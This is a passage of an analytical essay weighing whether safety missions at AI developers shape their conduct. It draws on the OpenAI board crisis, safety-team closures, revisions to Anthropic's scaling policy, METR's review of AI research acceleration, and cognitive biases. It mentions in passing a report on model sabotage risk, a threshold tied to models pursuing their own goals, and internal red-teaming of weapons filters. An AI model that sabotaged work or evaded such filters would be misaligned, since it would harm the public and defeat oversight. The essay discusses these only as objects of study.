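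The other document is a text message. During the weekend after the firing, the directors explained to Murati why they thought Altman could not be chief executive. She then texted Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits" and didn't want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence). She was writing privately to a man she was trying to help, so she had little reason to make the directors sound principled. It's hard to imagine Hewlett-Packard's directors giving anyone that impression. The message is Murati's summary, not the directors' own words, but it's probably the best piece of evidence that the mission influenced them.

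The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, connects a particular alleged lie with a particular safety check, but the three accounts of it may provide little more confirmation than one would. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. McCauley gave a similar account, and Sutskever's memo contains another. But Sutskever had heard the story from Murati, and McCauley had read about Altman's behavior in Sutskever's memo. Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

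On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that it did not rule on the merits of his complaint. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The outcome does not establish which of the three readings is correct. Even a ruling on the merits would have addressed whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust, not why four directors fired Altman.

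The evidence best fits a mixture of the management and defeat readings. The directors fired Altman because they did not trust him, and their distrust mattered more to them because of what they thought OpenAI was building. They then lost the struggle over his removal. Their motives are less certain than their defeat, since D'Angelo's reasons remain much less clear than those of the other three directors.

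### Why a safety researcher signed the letter

The defeat reading often comes with the harsh view that almost none of OpenAI's employees cared much about its mission once their jobs and shares were at risk. This view is based on the letter for Altman's return, which about 95 percent of them signed.

Rosie Campbell worked on long-term safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and left after the company dissolved her team. She told the jury that she signed the employee letter only because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought was even less likely to be devoted to AI safety (*Sam Altman had a bad day in court*).

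Her testimony changes what we can infer from a signature. If the alternative to Altman had been a stable OpenAI under a more cautious chief executive, an employee who cared about safety might well have refused to sign. But Microsoft had promised jobs to the entire staff, and Altman was going to run its new AI lab, so by Monday refusing to sign no longer looked like a way to get a more cautious OpenAI. Employees who cared only about safety and those who cared only about money could both prefer Altman's return to the company's collapse, so a signature was very weak evidence of indifference to safety.

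Only about 32 employees had not signed the letter by Monday afternoon, so if, say, 100 OpenAI employees put safety first, at least about 68 of them must have signed. Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to fire Altman, and few people would accuse him of indifference to safety. He later testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction, and called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary".

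Campbell gave her explanation two and a half years later, after leaving the company unhappy with its direction, and hindsight may have made her motives look clearer than they were. She was also only one of more than 700 people who signed, and others surely did so out of loyalty to Altman or to protect the value of their shares. Her testimony shows that we can't infer from the letter whether the staff were committed to safety, but it doesn't show that they were.

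Microsoft's role in the crisis suggests how the safety mission lost out. The company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he wanted to protect that investment. His offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff could work without changing anyone's values, because it changed what would happen if the board held firm. Even people who shared the directors' worries had a reason to oppose them.

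The directors made Altman's return much easier by handling the firing badly. They gave the staff no evidence for the decision and had not expected it to destabilize the company. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Murati's concerns had played a large part in the decision, but Toner complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team so (Field). Murati thought the board had not followed a process people could trust (Robertson, Lopatto and Field). A better-prepared board might have kept Altman out, so the board's defeat is weaker evidence than it first appears that money always beats a safety mission.

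### What one case can establish

One well-documented case can show that a mechanism has operated at least once. OpenAI's mission had produced a board whose independent members held no equity and had a duty to something other than profit. These directors removed a chief executive whom investors wanted to keep, and at least one of them was willing to lose the company as a result. This is strong evidence against the claim that a safety mission is only ever marketing. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others, and it is weakest for the link between the directors' distrust of the chief executive and their concern for safety.

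The case provides very little information about how often the mechanism would operate elsewhere. A single example could occur whether boards with a safety mission act on that mission in 10 percent of serious conflicts or 90 percent. People also study this conflict because the board acted. If a board had the same doubts about its chief executive but kept quiet, there would be no crisis to investigate.

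Other firms also differ from OpenAI in ways that affect the mechanism. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may protect its directors from investors better than OpenAI's structure did, but the founders' voting majority may make those directors less willing to confront the founders. Anthropic has also had three years to learn from OpenAI's mistakes. Sutskever's memo and Murati's messages cannot show which of these differences would matter most.

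Even for OpenAI, the case can't establish how much the mission changed the company's conduct, as distinct from its directors' intentions. The new board set up a whistleblower hotline and a committee on the mission, and tightened the conflict-of-interest rules. But Campbell worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. If she was right, the old directors' most dramatic intervention for the mission may have left OpenAI less careful than doing nothing would have.

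## Closed safety teams and rewritten safety policies as evidence

Six months after the board crisis, OpenAI closed its superalignment team. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't keep the risks of its models acceptable. Both events changed many people's judgments about safety-branded developers, but they help distinguish those developers from the rest only if such events are more likely at one kind of firm than at the other. Their value as evidence therefore depends on how often companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft do similar things.

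### Base rates and exposure

The base rate of an event is how often it happens across all comparable firms. To estimate one, an analyst also has to count exposure, meaning how much opportunity each firm had for the event to happen:

rate = number of events / exposure

As far as the public knows, Mistral and DeepSeek have never had a large team working on catastrophic risks that they could close, so the lack of closures at these firms isn't evidence that they care about safety.

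Suppose each safety team has a 10 percent chance of closing in a given year, independently of the others. A firm with one team then has a 10 percent chance of at least one closure that year, a firm with five has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵), and a firm with none has no chance. Judging firms by their number of closures therefore tends to make those that set up the most teams look worst.

### The superalignment team

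On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI pledged it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured.

OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its 2023 computing capacity would have become a smaller share of the total each year as capacity grew. If capacity tripled annually (an invented rate), the pledged amount would be under 7 percent of the total in 2024 and about 2 percent in 2025. OpenAI also didn't explain how it would spread the allocation over the four years.

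Sutskever and Leike announced on 14 May 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI. Three days later Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it was dissolving the team and moving its remaining members into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

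Fortune then reported, based on interviews with about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this. Altman and Greg Brockman answered Leike with a general defense of the company's safety record. In August 2024 Altman restated the pledge as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety work across the whole company. This version is easier to meet, because a company-wide total can include routine work such as training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. In Altman's favor, the 2023 announcement had said other teams would contribute too.

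The reported shortage of computing power is better evidence than the team's closure. A company can have decent reasons to spread safety researchers across its other teams, but when it refuses them chips, it is directly choosing other work over theirs. The details come mostly from anonymous sources, though Leike made the basic complaint under his own name. No other developer has made a comparable public pledge of computing power, so there is no base rate for how often such pledges are broken.

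People who cite the closure also tend to forget that OpenAI's creation of the team is evidence too. Suppose a developer with an effective mission has a 50 percent chance of creating such a team and, if it does, a 20 percent chance of closing it within a year. For an ordinary developer, suppose the chance of creating one is 10 percent and the chance of then closing it is 40 percent. Given that the team exists, its closure has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, which is evidence against an effective mission. Creation and closure together have a ratio of (0.5 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.4), or 2.5, which is evidence for one.

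A skeptic can reply that announcing a team is easy and attracts researchers. If an ordinary developer would have announced one 40 percent of the time, the combined ratio drops to 0.63. The disagreement is then about how many companies without a mission would have announced such a team in 2023. None of the others announced one with a pledge of that size.

### Closures at other firms

OpenAI is one of several large AI companies that have broken up a team of this kind. The table relies on press reports, most of which the companies confirmed at least in part.

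| Date | Developer | Team | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta | Responsible Innovation | Disbanded it and said the work would continue in other teams |
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Ethics and society | Laid off the remaining members, about seven people, but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI |
| November 2023 | Meta | Responsible AI | Moved most members to its generative AI product group |
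| January 2024 | Google | Responsible Innovation | Reorganized it after its leader left |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Superalignment | Moved the remaining members to other research groups |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | AGI Readiness | Dissolved it and offered members a chance to find other jobs inside the company |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Mission Alignment | Reassigned its six or seven members |

xAI is missing because nobody has reported a formal closure there. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of its small safety staff had left within weeks, and former employees told The Verge the next month that safety work at the company was effectively dead. Because xAI never had much of a safety team to dissolve, a count of closures makes it look better than OpenAI.

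The dates in this record also need checking. According to Piedmont Exedra, Rosie Campbell testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both her AGI Readiness team and the superalignment team. But OpenAI had confirmed in May 2024 that it had disbanded the superalignment team, so either Campbell or the reporter conflated two events.

Closure rates can be roughly estimated from the five years 2022 to 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had three safety team closures in ten firm-years, or 0.30 per firm-year. Google, Meta and Microsoft had four in fifteen firm-years, or 0.27 per firm-year. The ratio of the two rates is about 1.1, so a closure provides about half a decibel of evidence, which is very little.

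With only seven closures, the estimate is very uncertain. An exact 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.16 to 6.6, so a large difference in either direction remains possible. Counting firm-years also doesn't account for how many teams each company ran. If the two safety-branded developers had on average twice as many teams as the other three, their closure rate per team would be about half as high.

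The evidence also depends on which teams are counted. The groups at Microsoft, Meta and Google dealt mostly with harms such as bias and privacy violations. If only teams concerned with highly advanced AI count, all three closures happened at OpenAI, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no widely reported closure. Anthropic has a clear safety mission and Google DeepMind's is disputed, so the pattern seems to reflect something about OpenAI more than the effect of having a mission.

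Whether a team's work continued is more informative than whether the team kept its name. Campbell's team had studied the risks of advanced AI, especially the risk that a few companies would control too much of it. She could have applied for other jobs at OpenAI but saw none that would let her do that work. She told the jury that "it would be difficult to achieve the mission" without that work. Outsiders rarely get such information about Meta or Microsoft, whose former employees have not had to testify about it.

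### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of if-then promises. If a model gained a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. It grouped the safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The table follows the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the last column is a judgment about whether each version left Anthropic freer or more constrained.

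| Version | Date | Main changes | Effect on constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Introduced the safety levels and the promise to pause | – |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; turned the one for self-replicating AI into a mere checkpoint; full testing every six months instead of three | Mostly looser |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold for state programs; split the AI research threshold in two; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
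| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause; added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause anyway | Little change |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
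| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold; required disclosure of redactions; gave fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Mixed |

Anthropic had weakened its commitments several times before February 2026. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, narrowed a security standard eight days before the company first activated its ASL-3 safeguards and had to meet that standard. Anthropic said that few employees would be able to steal a model and that the main danger at this level came from misuse by large numbers of users. That is plausible, but the timing is also what one would expect if the company was going to miss the original standard.

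When it replaced version 1.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. These lapses were small, and a company that made the same mistakes without disclosing them would not have them on its record.

### Three ways to code version 3.0

To use version 3.0 as evidence, an analyst has to decide what kind of event it was. At least three codings are defensible.

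One interpretation is that Anthropic broke a promise. The best support for this comes from Anthropic's own *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which describes the old policy as a commitment to keep risks acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Replacing that commitment with one that depends on what rivals do is hard to describe as a clarification.

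Another reading is that Anthropic stated more frankly a commitment that had always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund found the clause in a footnote. In version 1.0 of the policy, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 made it much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, though Anthropic would then press the American government to act. Williams and Freund therefore argue that all the old commitments were conditional in principle.

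The escape clause explains the 2024 policy better than the 2023 policy. If Anthropic weakened its promise, the important step may have been the footnote in version 2.0, which the company did not list among that version's most notable changes. Version 3.0 then moved the condition into the main text, where it was widely noticed.

The third coding treats version 3.0 as one instance of an industry-wide retreat. Axios reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the weakened pause pledges at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "moving the goalposts". Under this coding, every large American developer with such a pledge weakened it, except perhaps any that the reviewers left out.

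The next table gives invented but reasonable probabilities for each description and shows how they would change a starting belief of 50 percent that the mission affects costly decisions.

| Coding | Chance if the mission has an effect | Chance if it has none | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer breaks a costly promise | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 29% |
| A developer openly admits that its promise depends on rivals | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 55% |
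| A developer with a pause pledge weakens it when others do | 80% | 80% | 1.0 | 50% |

All three rows describe the same document. The ratio of 1/2 used earlier for this revision is based on the assumption that it was close to a broken promise. Strictly, the evidence is everything that happened, including the lost promise, the public explanation, the new reports and the rivals' behavior, and each row's label leaves some of that out. A ratio between about 0.5 and 1 seems fair, because the promise mattered and Anthropic gave it up, but companies without a safety mission also gave up promises.

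### The defense and the critics

Anthropic (2026) claims that its old policy partly worked. The policy led the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. But the danger thresholds were much less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high. Governments were also less interested in regulation than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the future safeguards looked impossible for a single company to implement.

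Anthropic adds that it could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. This is a good point in favor of the frank coding, because those levels were still mostly undefined, and a company that cared only about appearances could have done this and attracted far less criticism.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, isn't a neutral witness, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. His defense differs from the official one. He argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a long pause, so staff were under great pressure to conclude that it had not. He also thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 target led many departments to cooperate on making the filters hard to evade, which he doubts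 they would have done otherwise. The next level required protection against hackers working for governments, and there was no realistic plan for achieving it.

Karnofsky accepts and regrets that Anthropic gave people the impression it had bound itself to pause. He never saw a unilateral pause as a goal of safety policies. He thinks pausing while the evidence is ambiguous would look like crying wolf and would help less careful rivals. He also doubts that any frontier developer would slow down much because of such a policy.

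That last admission supports most of what skeptics of the mission effect claim about decisions that require a large sacrifice. The story about the filters supports a smaller effect, on safeguards that require some sacrifice but don't threaten the company's position. Together, the admission and the story fit a modest effect better than a large one or none.

Critics object that a promise to pause is valuable because keeping it would hurt. Recruits, donors and lawmakers had relied on the promise, and Anthropic had done little to correct them. The critics can also point to the timing. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their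 own. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed that threshold. Anthropic still did the work in this instance, publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, much like the critics, mainly because Anthropic seemed more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the promise, and because a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They became more positive after looking at the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly and published more about its risks. They prefer the last option.

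They changed their minds because they stopped comparing the new policy with the old one as written and started comparing it with what Anthropic would probably have done under the old one. They had already thought a pause unlikely, so they saw little loss in the revision. Someone who had expected Anthropic to pause would see a much larger loss, and would be right to react more strongly.

Critics still object that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. They also say it could have promised a minimum budget or staff for its goals, which would have cost little. And they argue that if no company can stay competitive while being careful alone, Anthropic should lobby harder for rules that bind all of them. This is a fair test of its sincerity, because a company that regrets having to drop a promise should want laws that make the promise practical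 to keep.

### Rivals' revisions

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their policies depend on competitors' actions before version 3.0 appeared. In February 2025 Google DeepMind revised its framework to say that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That April OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had put a broader escape clause in the small print of its policy in October 2024, before either company's change, but such a clause did not appear in its main text until after both. Meta's framework of February 2025 had included a promise to stop developing a model if Meta found critical risks it could not reduce, and Meta is also on the reviewers' list.

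As with safety teams, the comparison should include only developers that had something to weaken. DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no framework of this kind by the end of 2025, so they had no pledge to weaken. Of the four developers the reviewers listed as having retreated from their pledges, two have a clear safety mission and two do not. With uniform priors and two retreats out of two, the best estimate of the chance that a pledge weakens is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75 percent, for both kinds of firm, so the likelihood ratio is 1. However, a list of firms that retreated leaves out any that kept their pledges, and xAI, which did have a framework, would have to be checked separately.

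Firms with the same number of retreats could still differ in what they offered in exchange. Williams and Freund found that no frontier developer other than Anthropic explained in a structured way why it had decided to go ahead with its models, including those it used only internally. If Anthropic replaced a promise with detailed reports while others dropped theirs without a replacement, the retreats were not equivalent.

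### Direction and level

Much of the anger at Anthropic is about its promises becoming weaker, but the mission effect depends on how careful the firm still is. Suppose three firms' safeguards rate 8, 4 and 0 out of 10, and a year later they rate 6, 3 and 0. The best firm has declined the most, and the worst has not declined at all because it had nothing to give up. The best firm still leads the middle one, though its lead has shrunk from 4 points to 3.

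The July 2026 index gives some idea of the levels that remained after version 3.0. The four firms the reviewers criticized for weakening their pledges still had the four best grades for safety frameworks, from Anthropic's B- to Meta's C-. Both safety-branded developers scored higher than the other two.

Version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's plans for future safeguards, especially security strong enough to stop theft by governments, which became a recommendation to the whole industry. It did not lower any safeguard already in place. However, a safeguard in use can be weaker than the one on paper. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that it had missed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

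The weaker, nonbinding goals have at least produced some work. One was to build an internal system that finds ways around the weapons filters at least as well as all the outside hackers in Anthropic's reward program combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident of success when it set the goal. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reported that, by its own assessment, it had met the goal in October, almost three months early.

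### The threshold in late 2026

What remained of the policy was tested in autumn 2026. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers its AI research threshold crossed if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as before, automated research could plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because progress does not speed up in proportion to research effort.

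METR had already found, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In August, Anthropic rated the risk as low and said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. It was less confident in the private version it showed METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below a twofold speed-up and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

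METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In a separate assessment the same day, most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

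Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

This sequence is as ambiguous as version 3.0. Critics can say that Anthropic gave the public a more reassuring account than the one in its private report, and conceded the point only after an outsider read both. Defenders can say that Anthropic invited the outsider in and accepted an unwelcome conclusion within a week, shortly before its shares began trading. Both descriptions are accurate. The difference between the public and private wording is probably the most damaging detail, because readers needed to know about the uncertainty.

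Differences in outside scrutiny again complicate the comparison with rivals. METR called its access to Anthropic's data unprecedented. Nobody has caught Google DeepMind or Meta understating how much AI speeds up their research, but no outsider had been given comparable access. METR's access also had limits. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

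Crossing the threshold has fairly mild consequences under the current policy. If Anthropic redacts important parts of a risk report on such a model, it must let an outside reviewer read the full text and comment publicly. It must delay development only in two situations: if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Under version 2.2, the nearest equivalent threshold would have required security that could stop theft by governments, and Anthropic would probably have had to pause or use the escape clause. The February revision therefore had a practical effect within nine months, which supports the critics who said it gave up something real.

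On 30 November, Anthropic slowed down anyway, but news organizations disagreed about what it had done. Nolan described a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported a six-week delay of a single model. An analyst could code the event as a pause in development, the kind of act Anthropic had stopped promising in February, or as a late product launch, which is common at ordinary software companies.

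The policy did not clearly require the delay, so the delay is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a disadvantage for safety without a binding promise. But six weeks is short, and Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable. He said publicly that he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January. A longer delay, while rivals released new models, would put Anthropic at a much greater disadvantage and would be harder to explain as ordinary business caution.

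## How stories shape the verdict and what guards against it

A critic can call Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 publicity for a newly listed firm, while a defender can call it proof that the company never needed a binding promise to pause. A conclusion is narrative-driven when people weigh an episode by how well it fits a story like these, regardless of its likelihood ratio.

Good causal explanations are stories too. The best account of the OpenAI board crisis has characters, motives and a sequence of events, but evidence could have contradicted its steps. If Sutskever's memo had praised Altman's honesty, it would have been hard to maintain that distrust led the directors to fire him. When a conclusion is driven by narrative, the teller could have fit the opposite evidence into the story just as easily. Stories also become more convincing as the teller adds steps, even though each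 step makes the whole story less likely to be true. If each of four steps has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent.

### Knowing the ending

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes the classic experiment on how being told an outcome changes judgment. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage but were also told, in an added sentence, that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups.

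In one version, students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance. Those who read that the British had won said the rest of the passage made a victory 57 percent likely. In all 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The odds roughly doubled. The reported outcome also affected which facts students thought mattered. Those who read that the British had won gave much more weight to the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

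When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, the average effect was still 9.2 points.

Attempts to replicate this finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The team that succeeded also replicated a related 1977 experiment with 608 participants, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight bias*, count more than 800 papers that feature the bias, including studies of labor disputes, terrorist attacks and medical diagnoses. The bias very probably exists, but its size in any particular setting is uncertain.

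People who follow AI companies know far more about them than Fischhoff's students knew about Nepal, so his numbers may not carry over. The mechanism could still distort a likelihood ratio. Suppose a safety team had a 25 percent chance of being closed whether or not the company's mission has an effect, so that the true ratio is 1. If a critic doubles the odds of closure only under the explanation she already favors, that 25 percent becomes 40 percent, and she gets a ratio of 1.6 from an event that doesn't support either explanation.

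Outcomes also affect how people judge the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has a heart operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision to operate from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They knew the odds, so they learned nothing new about the decision from the result. Yet they rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average when the patient did well.

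In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original. Even among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count, it was 0.64 standard deviations.

This applies fairly directly to OpenAI's directors. Had Altman stayed out, many of the people who now call their decision reckless might call it brave. But Baron and Hershey also explain that a bad result is reasonable evidence of a bad decision when observers don't know what the decision-makers knew. In November 2023 outsiders knew almost nothing about the directors' reasoning, so Altman's quick return was a useful clue that they had decided badly. Now that the memo and the testimony are public, his return deserves much less weight. The criticism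 that the directors prepared badly doesn't depend on the outcome, because Sutskever himself described the process as rushed.

### The halo around a company

In 1975 the psychologist Barry Staw tested whether people's descriptions of a group depend on how well they believe it performed. Collins's *Assessing business performance* recounts the experiment, in which groups projected a company's sales and earnings from financial data and then received random feedback on how well they had done. Members who believed they had done well described their group as cohesive, motivated and open to change, while those who believed they had done badly remembered poor communication and low motivation.

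Staw's participants were students who had worked together for only 30 minutes, so they might have had little to go on except the feedback. In *The Attribution Process and Organization Research*, McElroy (1979) reports that he and two colleagues found the same effect in groups with a shared history. He then ran his own experiment with 164 students, again with random feedback. Good feedback raised seven of nine ratings, including those of the group's ability and its leader's behavior, but not the rating of its communication. McElroy also expected the people most involved in the task to react most to the feedback, but three of 18 comparisons suggested that less involved members relied on it more. This evidence is weak, but it's a little worrying because outsiders who judge companies are also less involved.

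Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, argues that the halo effect, in which a general impression influences particular judgments, has spoiled much popular business research. In the late 1990s, the press praised Cisco for its strategy and its care for customers. After the technology bubble burst, the press criticized Cisco for the same things, although the company had changed little.

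One of Rosenzweig's examples, the 1994 bestseller *Built to Last*, is close to the question of mission effects. The book compared 18 "visionary" companies with 18 less outstanding rivals and concluded that a strong core ideology helped set the best companies apart. Its authors read more than 100 books and consulted more than 3,000 documents, but many of those sources described the companies after they had become famous successes, when writers were likely to credit them with strong values. Over the next five years, more than half of the 18 visionary companies failed to match the stock market. Rosenzweig accepts that some decline was to be expected, but thinks a decline this large is hard to explain if the book had found the real causes of success.

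He mainly distinguishes between noise and bias. Random errors tend to cancel out as researchers collect more data, but errors that all point the same way do not. If reviewers start with the impression that Anthropic is the careful company, adding more reviewers with the same impression won't correct the bias. Anthropic was first or tied for first in all six domains of the July 2026 safety index. A halo effect could produce that pattern, and so could Anthropic really being more careful. Its grades ranged from D+ to B+, so the reviewers did not let one impression determine every grade.

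### Faith in small samples

In 1971 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people at two professional meetings this question: Suppose an experiment on 20 subjects has confirmed your theory, with a result 2.23 standard errors from zero. What is the chance that a new group of 10 subjects will give a significant result on its own, in a one-sided test?

The median estimate of the chance that the second experiment would reach significance was 85 percent. If the true effect is exactly what the first experiment found, the expected result for half as many subjects is 2.23 × √(10/20), or about 1.58 standard errors. The threshold is 1.64, so the chance is slightly below one half. Only 9 of the 84 people who replied gave an answer between 40 and 60 percent. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the belief in the law of small numbers, the expectation that a small sample will closely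 resemble the whole. Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer later showed that people do consider sample size when the question is put in certain other ways, so the mistake is common but not universal.

This finding carries over to AI companies more easily than the others, because the respondents were trained researchers and the error concerns arithmetic. Both clearly safety-branded developers have weakened a pledge. Two cases support at most about the earlier estimate of a 75 percent chance that the next such company will do the same, though people may be tempted to treat it as certain.

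### One revision, two stories

Most arguments about version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, which dropped the promise to pause, treat it as either a betrayal or an act of candor. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts both descriptions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanks Anthropic for announcing that it would not keep its promises, but also says it broke promises people had relied on. He quotes an observer who noticed that critics mostly talked about duties and defenders mostly about consequences. Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, replied that both sides were right. He thought the old policy was unworkable, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking it.

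If both descriptions can be true, they aren't rival hypotheses. Neither describes what a similar company without a safety mission would have done, so we could settle the argument over betrayal and still learn nothing about the mission's effect.

Participants also disagreed about what people had believed beforehand. The best evidence is what they wrote at the time. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a skeptic that the conditions under which the company would pause were "very clear" and that anyone who missed them had not read the policy. Habryka adds that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. His account is plausible, but the conversations were private and he described them after the policy had changed. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

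Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity, wrote that he had never put any trust in the policy and that others should stop being surprised when he turned out to be right. In an online discussion, one participant asked where he had predicted this, searched, and found nothing. The participant then quoted Yudkowsky's own essay *Hindsight bias*, which describes how people who know an answer overestimate how predictable it was. Someone else replied that Yudkowsky had made such predictions in 2024 in front of at least 30 people, including Anthropic staff. The first participant agreed that those people should count them, but said everyone else would be relying on two-year-old memories.

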